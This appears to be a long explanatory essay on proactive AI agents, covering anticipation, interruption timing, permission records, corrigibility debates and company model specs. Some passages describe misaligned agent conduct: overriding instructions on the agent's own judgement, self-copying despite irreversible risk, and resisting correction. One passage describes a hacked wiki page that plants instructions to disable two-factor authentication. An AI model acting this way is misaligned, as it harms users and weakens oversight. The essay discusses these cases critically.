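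Much of that computation had moved to an earlier time. But when the model could reuse its notes for several questions about the same background, the average cost per question was 2.5 times lower, assuming that computing while the user waits is ten times as expensive as computing in advance. The method also worked better when the question was easy to predict from the background. An agent preparing for a sales meeting could calculate totals and changes from last week, and identify unusually weak regions, without knowing which of these the user will ask about.

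*Speculative execution* has a much shorter horizon. Computer processors have long guessed the next instruction and started on it, discarding the result if the guess was wrong. An agent can do the same while it waits for a slow tool or a reply from the user. Suppose it has asked whether the user wants the old or the new sales divisions, and the query takes 40 seconds either way. If it thinks "new" is 70% likely, it can run that query while the user is typing, which saves up to 28 seconds on average. Running both queries saves up to 40 seconds every time, but one result is thrown away.

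In *Speculative Actions* (2025), Ye, Ahuja and colleagues built agents in which a fast model guesses the next action of a slower one, and the agent starts on it while the slower model is still working. The guesses were right up to 55% of the time. A wrong guess doesn't make the final result worse, because the agent uses the early work only if the slower model chooses the same action. But this holds only if the agent can discard the step completely, as it can with a database query but not with a sent email.

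### ProAct, step by step

*Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combines prediction, idle-time research and delivery in an agent called ProAct. In one example, a user asks it to schedule a project review for ten the next morning. ProAct answers, saves anything worth remembering about the user and the project, and then does research during the pause before the next message.

It starts by predicting up to three things the user may need next, and drops any with confidence below 0.6. Here it predicts that the user will want slides, a summary of the project's risks, and an agenda. It can also add gaps it has noticed in its own memory, such as an outdated definition of a project measure.

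ProAct then gives each candidate four scores out of 100: how relevant it is to the user, how much information is missing, how much the work would add to what is already in memory, and how timely it is. It researches candidates that average at least 60. The slides score 95, 80, 90 and 95, an average of 90. The risk summary averages 83, but the agenda averages only 54 because ProAct already has templates from earlier meetings.

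For each chosen candidate, ProAct first checks its memory and searches only for what is missing. If it finds very little there, it breaks the topic into smaller questions and searches for answers one by one. It turns the results into a short document with links to the evidence.

Finally, ProAct decides whether to show the document immediately. It estimates the document's value to the user, subtracts the estimated disruption of showing it, and adds 50. Anything above 40 qualifies for a notification. The slides have a value of 88 and a disruption of 22, so ProAct shows them immediately. The risk summary also qualifies, but ProAct sends only the best document immediately and keeps the rest for a later reply. Documents that don't qualify stay in memory in case the user asks for them.

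Two of these settings are questionable. The added 50 lets a document qualify even when its estimated disruption exceeds its estimated value by up to ten points, which biases ProAct towards interrupting. Confidence is used only in the first filter, so a need with a confidence of 0.61 gets the same priority as one with 0.95 if their four marks are equal. Under Horvitz's rule, the more likely need would come first.

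### What ProAct's results show

Hu and colleagues tested ProAct on ProActEval, a set of 200 invented conversations in 40 areas such as tax filing and group travel. Each conversation has a fact sheet and an ordered list of things the user needs to know, some of which become predictable once the user has asked about others. For example, someone who asks how much their employer adds to their pension will probably want to know how to enrol. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played the user, asking about each need in turn and skipping any that ProAct had already covered.

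| Average per conversation | No preparation | Research without prediction | Full ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns until every essential need was covered | 8.11 | 8.04 | 6.91 |
| Turns in which the user had to ask | 9.14 | 9.04 | 8.08 |
| Share of claims the fact sheet didn't support | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Extra tokens used | 0 | 69,800 | 111,800 |

ProAct needed 14.8% fewer turns and 11.7% fewer questions from the user than an assistant that only waited, and its rate of unsupported claims (hallucinations) was 28.1% lower. Prediction mattered, because idle-time research without it shortened conversations by less than 1%.

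The simulated user makes the first two gains look more certain than they are. It always took in information the assistant volunteered and never asked about it again, while a real person might skim past it. Extra reading also didn't count as effort, so an assistant could improve its score by making every answer longer.

A simpler comparison system casts more doubt on whether anticipation explains the saving in turns. It showed GPT-4o the whole fact sheet at each turn and asked whether there was anything to offer. It anticipated only 32 of the 1,572 predictable needs, while ProAct anticipated 703. Yet it finished in an average of 7.15 turns, achieving about four-fifths of ProAct's saving. The number of turns may depend less on anticipation than on how completely an assistant answers the current question.

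Preparing in advance sometimes made results worse. In a conversation about which museum objects to conserve first, the waiting assistant covered all 14 needs, while ProAct covered seven despite anticipating some of them correctly. Hu and colleagues suggest that volunteered information can redirect a conversation or replace a proper answer. ProAct was no faster than the waiting assistant in five of the 40 areas, and slower in three of those.

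### Waste, stale results and side effects

ProAct used about 93,000 extra tokens (the chunks of text a language model processes) for every turn it saved. That may be worthwhile for a lawyer preparing a case but not for someone asking about bin collections. More searching didn't reliably help. When Hu and colleagues raised the search limit from four to 16 on a subset of 50 conversations, the share of predictable needs that ProAct anticipated rose from 25% to 43%, but the number of turns levelled off. The additional searches mostly addressed needs that were less important or came up late.

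Prepared work can also go out of date. Suppose there is a 1% chance each hour that someone corrects a sales figure. A summary finished at 9 p.m. on Sunday then has an 11% chance of being wrong by 9 a.m. on Monday, while one finished at 8:30 that morning has only a 0.5% chance. Shahaf and Horvitz conclude that when results lose value with age, an agent should finish them close to the time they are needed. But it can't leave the work too late, because the user asked before 8:45 on two of the 20 Mondays in the earlier record. The agent could do the stable parts early, such as the layout and the comparison with past years, and rerun the query for last week's figures just before showing the summary.

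Private preparation can also have effects outside the agent. Opening an email may mark it as read, and opening a shared document may show colleagues that the user is looking at it. A large query at nine on Monday may slow the database for everyone else. A web search reveals what the user may be about to ask, which is a problem if the subject is an illness or a planned takeover. Restricting an agent to reading, as OpenAI does with dots during unprompted research, prevents unwanted changes but not such disclosures.

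Even opening a link in advance can sometimes change data. In 2005, Google released Web Accelerator, which fetched the links on a page before the user clicked on them so that pages would load faster. Some web applications used ordinary links for commands such as "delete", so fetching those links deleted users' data. An agent that opens links in advance could do the same on any site that uses links this way and where the user is logged in.

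A wrong guess can also persist in the agent's memory. ProAct saves all the work it prepares and draws on it for later predictions. If it wrongly infers that someone is planning to move house and researches removal companies, it might later treat that research as evidence of the move. An agent can reduce this risk by labelling such material as its own guesswork and deleting it if the request never comes.

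### Waiting for a break

Once the draft is ready, the agent needs to choose a good moment to show it. Research on *interruptibility*, how disruptive an interruption would be at a given time, is older than language models. *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, 2003) starts from the psychological finding that people have limited attention and working memory, and argues that software should therefore weigh the value of information against the disruption of delivering it. Experiments from the same period found that interruptions do less harm at natural breaks and between tasks.

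Suppose the user is writing an email at 9:05 and the sales meeting starts at 9:30. Showing the summary now would take three minutes of their attention, including the time to get back into the email, while showing it after they press "send" would take one. The agent should wait, since the summary loses no value in the next few minutes. But it should also set a deadline, perhaps 9:20, and show the summary then even if the user hasn't paused, because a summary that arrives during the meeting is much less useful.

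Evidence from programmers fits this advice. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), Kuo and colleagues followed 15 professional developers for five days while a coding assistant made unrequested suggestions about the quality of their code. The developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came at boundaries in their work, such as just after they saved a finished set of changes. They dismissed 62% of those made in the middle of a task, such as after they turned down an edit.

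Timing probably doesn't explain all of that difference. Someone who has just rejected an AI system's edit may not want another suggestion from it, whenever it comes, and someone who has just finished a task may welcome a review. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to show the same suggestion at randomly chosen moments.

### A pause can mean two things

Breaks are harder to recognise in writing than in programming. Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, gave 16 employees of a large software company a text editor with AI "partners" they could design themselves. Participants chose what each partner should help with, which events should make it check for a chance to help, and what it should look for. One partner, for example, offered quotes for a character's inner monologue when it would help to know what the protagonist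 was thinking.

The possible events were a five-second pause, the end of a sentence, and a text selection. After each one, a language model read the draft and the last 15 seconds of typing and chose zero to two partners. A small tag then appeared beside the text and faded after 15 seconds unless the writer clicked it. This is only partly proactive by the stricter definition in the opening section, because the users chose the triggers, but the model still had to judge whether help was needed.

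The partners made 1,100 offers in a week, and the writers ignored 58% of them.

| Event before the offer | Offers | Ignored | Opened only | Asked the AI to write or edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 660 | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| End of a sentence | 295 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Selected text | 145 | 35% | 10% | 54% |

A pause was the worst of the three signals. The writer might be stuck, but they might also be thinking hard about the next sentence, which is a bad time to interrupt. Offers did best when the writer had selected text, which is unsurprising because pointing at something is closer to a request. Writers ignored more than half of the offers made at the end of a sentence, even though that is a kind of break.

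Despite this, participants gave the timing an average of 7.9 out of 10. They could ignore an offer by continuing to type, and several said this was why they liked the small tag at the edge of the screen. An agent can be less sure that an offer is wanted when an unwanted one causes so little disruption. Some complaints were even about offers that didn't come. One participant remembered thinking, "Oh, come on. That was a good time for one to like pop in." All the participants already used AI for writing at least weekly, so other people might have been less patient.

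The partners also didn't prepare anything in advance. The tag appeared in about a second, but the suggestion behind it took another eight to generate. An agent that drafted likely suggestions while the writer typed could avoid that delay, though by these figures most of the drafts would go unread.

### Why agents speak too early

In a group conversation, the agent can disturb several people at once, and the subject may change before it finds a chance to speak. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies timing separately, using a benchmark called PITCH. Groups of two to four people held typed conversations about research or planned a trip or event together. Afterwards, they wrote messages that could have helped, such as the price of a hotel. Each person then marked the best point in the conversation to send each message and the range of points they would have accepted.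 The benchmark contains 1,091 of these judgments, covering 384 messages.

The researchers then replayed the conversations to 15 AI models. At each turn, the model had to decide whether to post a given message now or wait, without knowing what came next. They tested 28 combinations of model and settings, and also gave the task to outsiders recruited online.

| | Models, live | Outsiders, live | Models, after reading everything |
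|---|---|---|---|
| Matched a participant's ideal point | 19.0% | 23.7% | 57.8% |
| Fell in a participant's acceptable range | 50.5% | 53.7% | 92.7% |
| Came before every acceptable range | 46.4% | 39.7% | – |

When the models could read the whole conversation first, they nearly always found an acceptable place for the message. Without seeing the rest, they struggled to predict whether a better moment was coming. They posted too early 46.4% of the time and too late only 1%. Where their reasoning was visible, 93% of the justifications for posting said only that the message was relevant to the current turn, and almost none mentioned waiting.

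The live task also makes early mistakes likely for anyone. The typical conversation had 52 turns, and the participants placed messages about halfway through on average. If a model has a 3% chance of posting wrongly at each turn, it has a 53% chance of doing so at least once in the first 25 turns. An agent that checks repeatedly must therefore be much more reliable at each check than one that decides only once.

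People do not clearly beat models at this. The outsiders made only 192 placements, so their lead of 4.7 percentage points on ideal timing could be due to chance. The model figures are also averages over all 28 set-ups, and the best set-up, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash with extended reasoning, matched an ideal point 32.8% of the time. There is also not always one correct answer, as all the participants agreed on the ideal point for only 30% of the messages.

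Speaking too early can do more harm when someone is using their hands. *Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that watch a person do a practical task, such as making a notebook with a binding machine, and give the next instruction when a step is complete. A late instruction wastes a few seconds, but an early one can confuse the person or cause a mistake. One wrong judgment in hundreds of video frames hardly affects a model's accuracy score, so the researchers measured the time saved and counted premature instructions. None of the models and prompting methods they tried was clearly best, and they think the technology needs much more work before user trials would be informative.

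### Raising a hand first

An agent can avoid some early interruptions by following an explicit rule about when to wait. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a document and then joins a video meeting by voice while the group discusses it. The agent speaks up if people get a fact from the document wrong or can't find one they need, but normally only if the problem comes up in at least two turns and nobody has resolved it. This gives the group a chance to correct itself.

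In simulated conversations, when a speaker made an error and the group then corrected it, Jarvis stayed silent 97% of the time. Without the waiting rule and the check for corrections, it stayed silent only 16% of the time and usually spoke before the group could fix the error. The drawback of waiting was that Jarvis raised only 77% of the errors that nobody corrected.

To enter a conversation, Jarvis either waits for about two seconds of silence and then speaks, or raises its hand on the screen and speaks only when someone invites it to. If nobody does within 60 seconds, it lowers its hand and drops the point. It also stops speaking when people talk over it. In a separate test, it stopped in 51 of 54 interruptions, typically within half a second.

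Twenty-three people tried both direct speech and hand-raising in live meetings about a research paper. Ten preferred hand-raising, five preferred direct speech, and eight said it depended. On a five-point scale where higher meant less intrusive, direct speech averaged 3.6 and hand-raising 4.7. Participants always tried hand-raising second, though, so the results may partly reflect their getting used to Jarvis. They rated Jarvis's timing as about equally appropriate with both methods, which suggests that they valued control over the interruption more than better timing.

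That control can make the information late. The typical wait for permission was 6.5 seconds, but one in ten waits lasted more than 50 seconds, and nine of the 164 interventions that Jarvis planned expired before anyone called on it. In one meeting, it answered a question after the group had changed topics because it could not detect the change. The 60-second limit is a crude substitute for detecting such changes. An agent with a finished sales summary could withdraw its offer when the meeting ends, which is a more natural limit.

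## What an agent may do without being asked

An agent needs little authority to draft the sales summary if only the agent sees the draft. Before emailing it to the sales team, the agent should consider whether the user wants the email sent and whether the user has authorised the agent to send it.

An agent can be confident that a user wants something without having permission to do it. On a working Monday, there may be a 94% chance that the user wants the summary emailed to their colleagues, even though they have never said the agent may email anyone. An agent can also have permission to send an email that nobody wants. This happens if the user has told it that it may send the summary every week, but then goes on holiday and the team cancels the meeting.

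Tang and colleagues have the agent discard unauthorised actions before it compares the others, because an agent can't learn what the user has authorised by predicting requests more accurately.

### The permission record

Their version of the permission record, which they call a "ledger", lists what the agent may act on, for what purpose, which actions it may take and when the permission expires. The agent's separate beliefs about the user can include a guess about how willing the user would be to grant permission, but the guess never counts as permission.

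Whatever the user does after the agent acts can change the agent's beliefs, whether they accept the help, ignore it, correct it or undo it. The record changes only when the software verifies that the user has given consent, changed the scope of a permission or withdrawn it. In simplified notation,

next record = K(current record, action taken, verified permission event)

where K is a fixed updating rule. The user's other reactions don't appear in the formula, so no number of them can widen the agent's authority. If the user sighs that they wish someone would just send these summaries, the agent should raise its estimate that they would agree to it. It still can't send anything, but it can ask, "May I email the summary to the sales team every Monday?" Asking remains possible even when the record leaves it unclear whether the agent may act.

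Suppose the agent has asked on eight Mondays whether to send that week's summary, and the user has said yes each time. Each yes approved one email, which the user could read first. The user may have agreed because they had checked the figures, and if the agent stops asking, they lose the chance to do that before the email is sent. Eight approvals are also weak evidence that the user would almost always agree. A user who refuses 30% of the time would still have a 6% chance of saying yes eight times in a row.

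If accepted offers widened an agent's authority, an agent that gained from having more authority would have an incentive to make many easy offers. Tang and colleagues warn more generally against maximising acceptance, because the agent then favours moments when people find it easy to say yes.

An office assistant who has sent the same report every week for a year will eventually stop asking, and most managers would be glad. The agent can get the same result by citing the user's eight yeses when it requests a standing permission, which lets it repeat an action without asking each time. With the values from the earlier Monday example, sending is worth 8.2 minutes on a working Monday and asking is worth 7.4, so a standing permission gains 0.8 minutes a week. If setting it up takes the user four minutes, they recover that time in five weeks.

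With a permission record, a question may be worth asking even when the agent is certain the user will say yes, because that answer lets the agent do something it couldn't do before.

The software also has to check where a permission came from. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the October 2026 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. A user asks ChatGPT to apply the new security rules posted on a company's internal wiki, and the page contains an instruction to switch off two-factor authentication and give administrator rights to outside accounts. Read literally, the user's request covers these changes, but ChatGPT should stop and ask before changing any setting because someone may have hacked the page.

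### Standing permissions in practice

A permission such as "you can send the summary" leaves a lot open. An invented but more useful entry for the Monday email might look like this:

| Part of the permission | Entry |
|---|---|
| Material | Last week's totals from the sales database, without customer names |
| Action | One email each Monday, between 8:30 and the start of the meeting |
| Recipients | The eight current members of the sales team |
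| Purpose | Preparing for the weekly sales meeting |
| Stop and ask if | The meeting is off, the mailing list has changed, or a figure fails a check |
| Expiry | After 13 weeks |
| Notice | Tell the user ten minutes before the email goes out |

The purpose matters because an agent often has information for one reason and could use it for another. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who has told ChatGPT about a pregnancy asks it to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. According to Clubic, ChatGPT should mention dietary restrictions and leave out the pregnancy. Telling ChatGPT about the pregnancy in private didn't authorise it to tell the user's colleagues.

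**Spending limits.** OpenAI also gives the example of standing permission to pay a supplier's recurring invoices without asking, as long as each is under $5,000. ChatGPT should still stop if the supplier's bank details change, which Clubic says is often how invoice fraud starts. The permission also needs a monthly cap, because a fraudster who learns the limit could send three invoices for $4,900 each.

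In OpenAI's example of booking a business trip to London, ChatGPT first proposes overall limits of $4,000 and 24 hours. It must not exceed either limit, even if doing so would serve the user's interests. If an ideal flight costs $4,100, it should ask the user. The user will sometimes miss a good flight because of this rule, but doesn't have to trust the agent's judgement about when to break it.

Permissions tend to outlast the reasons for them, so it helps to give them an expiry date. Suppose the company abolishes the sales meeting three weeks into a 13-week permission and the agent doesn't find out. It can send at most ten more emails, which waste 200 minutes at the earlier figure of 20 minutes each. Without an expiry date, there is no limit to how many it could send. But users have to renew permissions that expire, and people asked to renew dozens of them will probably start agreeing without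 reading them. Short periods make sense for payments and messages to outsiders, and longer ones for tasks like tidying the user's own drafts.

An email can't be reversed once people have read it, but if the agent tells the user about it and holds it for ten minutes, the user can cancel it in that time. Suppose the user catches half of the unwanted emails, losing one minute on each. The average loss from an unwanted email then falls from 20 minutes to 10.5, and the request probability above which sending is better than asking first falls from 90% to 81% (ignoring the time it takes to read the notices). But the hold doesn't give the agent permission to send, because a user who is away for those ten minutes hasn't agreed to anything.

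When a user cancels one email, the rule for updating the record lowers the agent's estimate that the user wants such emails but leaves the standing permission in place. That is reasonable if the user cancelled because of a wrong figure. But the agent can't tell whether the draft was bad or the user changed their mind, so it should still ask before sending the next one.

Users need to be able to override their earlier rules. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has asked ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, then asks it to order a chocolate fondant. ChatGPT should ask whether they want to make an exception, and order it if they confirm. If they ask for cupcakes for their child's class instead, ChatGPT should order them without asking, because the rule was only about impulse orders.

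In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suggests letting people bind themselves more tightly, with rules that take considerable effort to undo. This would suit someone with a gambling problem better than a single "are you sure?" prompt. It would be a bad default for an office agent, because a user who withdraws a permission usually needs the agent to stop at once.

### Serving likely wishes, or staying correctable

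A permission record limits what an agent may do, but it doesn't settle what the agent should aim for within those limits, or what it should do when nobody foresaw the situation. One answer is that it should do whatever the user would most likely want. This approach is useful because people can't list every task in advance, and answering questions takes time. Human assistants are valuable largely because they deal with things nobody thought to mention. The Monday calculation follows this approach, as does the household robot that makes the pie crust before Alice gets home.

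Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, argues instead that agents should be *corrigible*. By this he means that an agent should treat itself as a possibly flawed tool and focus on keeping its user able to find and fix its mistakes. He explains the idea through short stories about Cora, a corrigible agent, and Prince, the man she serves.

In one story, Cora finds a candle burning in a room that people rarely use. Prince can relight it if she blows it out and he wanted it lit, but the wax can't be recovered if he forgot about it and she leaves it burning. She blows it out, then tells him in case he had a reason for lighting it that can't wait. Nobody asked her to, so Harms's view allows agents to be proactive. It favours small steps that the user can reverse and that the agent reports.

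In another story, Prince sends Cora to buy bread. At the shop she overhears two townspeople saying that Prince can't tolerate gluten, and she has no way to check with him. An agent acting on his likely wishes would probably buy the gluten-free loaf, but Cora buys ordinary bread because that is the straightforward reading of her instructions and the shop accepts returns. This makes her behaviour easy to predict, but it means she will sometimes buy the wrong bread. Harms lists this "rigidity" among the downsides of corrigibility.

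Harms applies the same standard to acts of kindness. Ink, an agent he uses as a contrast, is told to throw away all the food in the pantry and gives the unexpired tins to a food bank. Most people would approve, but he counts this as a failure of corrigibility because Ink has replaced the instruction with her own idea of what is best. Cora would presumably mention the food bank and let Prince choose.

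Prince eventually complains that Cora keeps bothering him with reports about things like candles. They agree on what she should tell him at once, what can wait for a natural break, and what she should only write in her journal, and they set a date to review the arrangement. An office agent could similarly report immediately that it has emailed a client, but list renamed files in a weekly log.

### When the expected gain is positive

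Harms's disagreement with the expected-value rule is clearest in a numerical example. An agent has one chance to do something its user would value at +100, such as making a superior copy of itself. There is a 40% chance of an irreversible mistake, which the user would value at −100. The agent can't consult the user, and the only alternative is to do nothing. The expected gain is

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = +20

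so an agent that serves its user's preferences might well go ahead. Harms says a corrigible agent shouldn't, unless the user had already ordered it and confirmed that they understood the risks. He thinks a well-designed one might not even do the calculation, because the action falls outside the list of things it may do.

Harms's main reason is that the agent's picture of its user will contain errors. An agent devoted to satisfying preferences acts on those errors, and may resist correction because it estimates that the correction would make things worse. A partly corrigible agent is more likely to keep the simplest parts of corrigibility, such as allowing people to shut it down. He also doubts that people's preferences are consistent enough for an agent to maximise, and worries that an agent choosing between ways of making them consistent could end up manipulating its user.

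But an agent can also lose value by doing nothing. If it turns down 100 independent gambles with these odds and values, it gives up 2,000 points on average. Taking them all would have given it a 97% chance of coming out ahead. A user with a very cautious agent may never notice the loss, because missed opportunities don't lead to complaints.

That argument works when the user can survive each loss and the losses are unrelated. It is much weaker for Harms's example of a self-copying AI system, where one irreversible mistake could prevent anyone from making the other 99 choices. It also matters that his agent can't ask, because an agent that can ask a two-minute question seldom has to choose between acting on a guess and doing nothing.

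Doing nothing can also have irreversible effects, as with the candle. If an agent sees that a payment to a known fraudster will leave the user's account in five minutes, waiting may lose the money for good, while a temporary hold is easy to lift. Harms's view supports the hold if the agent has been given that power and reports what it did. He also acknowledges other drawbacks of his approach. In one story, Cora discovers a cheap treatment for stomach ulcers but never mentions it, because she was looking for ways to make money and saw no profit in it.

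For everyday office work, the case for extreme caution is fairly weak when a mistake wastes a few minutes and the user can fix it, but strong when the action is hard to reverse and the system that would act is also the one estimating what the user wants.

### Acting on predicted approval

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, proposed building some of this caution into the prediction itself. His *Corrigibility* (2017) discusses *approval-directed agents*, which choose actions by predicting, for each action a they consider, how the user would answer "how happy would you be if I did a?"

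A user may want a result without wanting the agent to act unasked. Suppose there is a 94% chance that the user wants their colleagues to have the summary, but only a 70% chance that they would be happy for the agent to send it without asking. With 70% in the earlier calculation, sending is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 minute. Asking is still worth 7.4 minutes, because the user would say yes whenever they wanted the email sent, so the agent asks even though it is nearly sure that they do.

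An approval-directed agent can be correctable for the same reason. It shuts down when someone presses the off button because it predicts that the person wants it to. Christiano argues that this needs only a rough model of people, because the agent can easily predict that they don't want to be deceived and do want the off button to work. He contrasts this agent with one that allows correction only because that serves the long-term values it thinks it shares with its user. If that second agent has those values slightly wrong, it and the user can become opponents.

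Eliezer Yudkowsky, who shaped much of the early debate on corrigibility, is less confident that a machine can easily make such predictions. He also worries that a principle learned from examples might lead to extreme behaviour once the system becomes much more capable. Christiano thinks this misunderstands how the principle would work inside the agent, but he accepts that learned corrigibility can fail in unfamiliar situations. He finds adversarial training the most plausible remedy, which means searching for inputs that make the system fail and training on them.

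If an agent learns what people approve of from their clicks, a user who presses "yes" without reading will look like one who approves of everything. Predicted approval can be wrong, so it can't replace a permission record. The record can determine which actions are available, and predicted approval can help the agent choose among them.

### What the companies tell their models

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to what people intend and open to human oversight. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes the order of authority, in which OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their own applications within them, and users guide the work within both.

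The passage most relevant to anticipated requests, which Mowshowitz quotes, is about a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made". By the same reasoning, a 94% forecast that the user will say yes to the Monday summary does not count as the user's approval.

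OpenAI lets models use what they know about a person. Infobae reports that if a user mentions valuing predictable hours and later compares job offers, the model can give weight to that preference, as long as it shows the user this assumption and lets them correct it.

The rule is stricter when the model acts on the outside world. In another example, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and an old restaurant order in their email mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to ask whether to add a note about the allergy. It rejects both ordering without mentioning the allergy and adding the note unasked, which would pass medical information to a new restaurant. Mowshowitz agrees with the principle but finds the example odd, since pad thai normally comes with crushed peanuts.

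OpenAI has also changed who can relax the rule on side effects, which are consequences of an action beyond the task itself. An earlier edition of the Spec, OpenAI (2025), listed controlling side effects among the ways to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes. According to Mowshowitz, who regrets the change, this used to be a "root" rule, which users can't override, but now they can override it. The change seems sensible for an agent with standing permissions, because a user who knows that a cleanup will delete old drafts should be able to allow it. The Spec describes OpenAI's aims, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company admits its current models don't fully follow it.

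Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Anthropic still gives specific guidance on going beyond a request. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one a user asked about, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. When waiting for a person during a long task would waste a lot of time, it should look for a way to ask them, or make its choices clear and reversible, and keep working. It should take particular care just before a destructive action, when pausing is most likely to be worthwhile.

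Anthropic also tells Claude not to take high-stakes actions on its own that the people it works for have prohibited, or would prohibit if asked. This resembles Christiano's test, but Claude uses its prediction only to rule actions out. Expecting people to say yes doesn't by itself authorise Claude to do anything important.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. THE Journal reported that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. OpenAI reaches the same conclusion in an example that Clubic describes. A user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. ChatGPT must not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

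The companies differ mostly in how much they leave to the model's judgement. Microsoft sets an order of priority, OpenAI works through many cases with explicit limits, and Anthropic gives Claude more freedom to act when a step is reversible and the stakes are low. All three are trying to shape that judgement, which can fail. A permission record enforced by separate software would block an unauthorised email even if the model had wrongly inferred that the user wanted it.

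### The Monday email without permission

Suppose it is a working Monday, there is a 94% chance that the user will ask the agent to email the team, and the user has never authorised it to do so. If the user is at their desk, nearly every approach would have the agent ask first. Only the bare expected-value rule would have it send the email without asking, which saves less than a minute. The choice of approach matters more if the user is on a flight that lands after the meeting.

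| Approach | User at their desk | User can't be reached |
|---|---|---|
| Serve likely wishes, by expected value | Send | Send |
| Require an entry in the permission record | Ask, then send | Keep the draft |
| Harms's corrigibility | Ask, then send | Keep the draft and leave a note |
| Christiano's predicted approval | Ask, if the user would mind not being asked | Send only if the user would approve of that under the circumstances |

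OpenAI's rule about predicted decisions suggests that the agent should leave the email as a draft, as does Microsoft's ranking of human control above finishing a task. Anthropic's guidance is less decisive, but Claude should probably hold the email too. A routine email to eight colleagues is hardly high-stakes, but nobody can unsend it, and the user has never let the agent write to other people.

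By the earlier estimates, leaving the draft unsent loses about eight minutes of expected value, a small loss for having an agent that doesn't write to people without permission. But if the missing summary would lose the company a contract, the user would have good reason to be angry with an agent that had it ready and did nothing. The agent can avoid most of this problem by checking the calendar earlier. If it sees on Friday that the user will be flying on Monday morning, it can ask then whether to send the summary.

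## Training an agent to act at the right time

A developer can set an agent's thresholds by hand, as in the Monday examples, or train the agent on data to learn when to act. Training needs examples of good and bad timing, and ordinary logs contain few of them. If a user asks for the sales summary at 9:05, the log shows that they wanted it then, but not whether they would have welcomed it at 8:40 or would have liked a warning about two overlapping meetings they never noticed.

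Several moments can also be equally good. The user might be happy to get the summary at any time between 8:40 and 9:10, but an agent trained to copy the log is penalized for offering it at 8:50 if the log shows a different time. LongNAP has the same problem because it is rewarded for matching what the user does next. Researchers have therefore looked for other training signals, including people's judgments of proposed tasks, records of which suggestions users accept, and labels added once the whole conversation is known.

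### Asking people to judge proposals

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Agent*, introduced ProactiveBench, the test of inferred needs that several of the systems described earlier use. They recorded people's typing, mouse movements, clipboard and browsing during coding, writing and daily life. A language model turned the records into short descriptions, such as someone opening a new browser tab. GPT-4o then simulated activity in 136 scenarios, using these descriptions as examples. The dataset has 6,790 simulated events for training and 233 real ones for testing.

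To collect human judgments, the researchers had nine language models propose tasks for each event. Three annotators then accepted or rejected five of the proposals, or marked that the user needed no help, and the majority judgment was final. An agent scores 1 if it proposes a task the user would accept or proposes nothing when the user needs no help, and 0 otherwise.

People can't judge every simulated event, so Lu and colleagues trained a small language model on 1,640 labelled cases to predict the annotators' verdicts. On another 120 cases, this *reward model* matched the verdicts 92% of the time. GPT-4o, without that training, matched only 51% because it accepted nearly everything, including every unneeded offer. The reward model rejected all the unneeded offers, but the percentages imply there were only 30, so its true error rate on them could be as high as 10%.

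The agents themselves improved less. Training raised the F1 score of Qwen2-7B, a small open model, from 60.7% to 66.5%, slightly above GPT-4o's 64.6%. The gain came mainly from better proposals, as the share that the reward model accepted rose from 44% to 50%. Qwen2-7B hardly learned to stay silent. Judging by its scores, it made a proposal at about 98% of the test events.

Lu and colleagues also let agents see the reward model's assessment of a draft proposal before deciding whether to make it. GPT-4o then made too few proposals. Its false alarms fell from 52% of proposals to 45%, but its recall fell from 98% to 57%. Letting it make three proposals at once worked better and cut false alarms to 36%, partly because the researchers counted a set as correct if any one of the three was acceptable, though a real user would have to read them all.

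The annotators were computer science students reading descriptions of events, so their labels reflect which offers look reasonable to an onlooker. The labels can be used to rule out some silly offers, such as the quick-start guide GPT-4o-mini offered to someone who had only double-clicked a programming tool's icon. But they don't measure how a user would feel about getting many offers in a day, even if each one was reasonable.

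### Learning from ignored suggestions

Code editors collect feedback from the actual user. When a programmer pauses, the editor may suggest a few words or lines in grey text after the cursor. The programmer presses Tab to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it, and developers can use either response as a label.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, used these labels to decide when GitHub Copilot, a popular coding assistant, should show nothing. Horvitz was on the team, and the rule has the same form as his threshold from 1999. A suggestion saves time on average only if the probability that the programmer accepts it is above

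P* = (time to check it + delay) / (time to write the code − time to edit an accepted suggestion)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that suggestions appear without delay and take four seconds to check. Writing the code by hand takes 25 seconds and tidying up an accepted suggestion takes five, so an accepted suggestion saves 20 seconds, not counting the check. The threshold is then 4/20, or 20%.

The researchers couldn't predict these times well, so they predicted only whether programmers would accept a suggestion. They had two weeks of data from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who saw about 169,000 suggestions and accepted roughly a fifth. Their system uses two models. The first uses only the code and recent history, and can stop Copilot from generating a suggestion, for example when the programmer has just rejected 30 in a row. When the first model's prediction is uncertain, Copilot generates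 the suggestion and the second model determines whether to show it.

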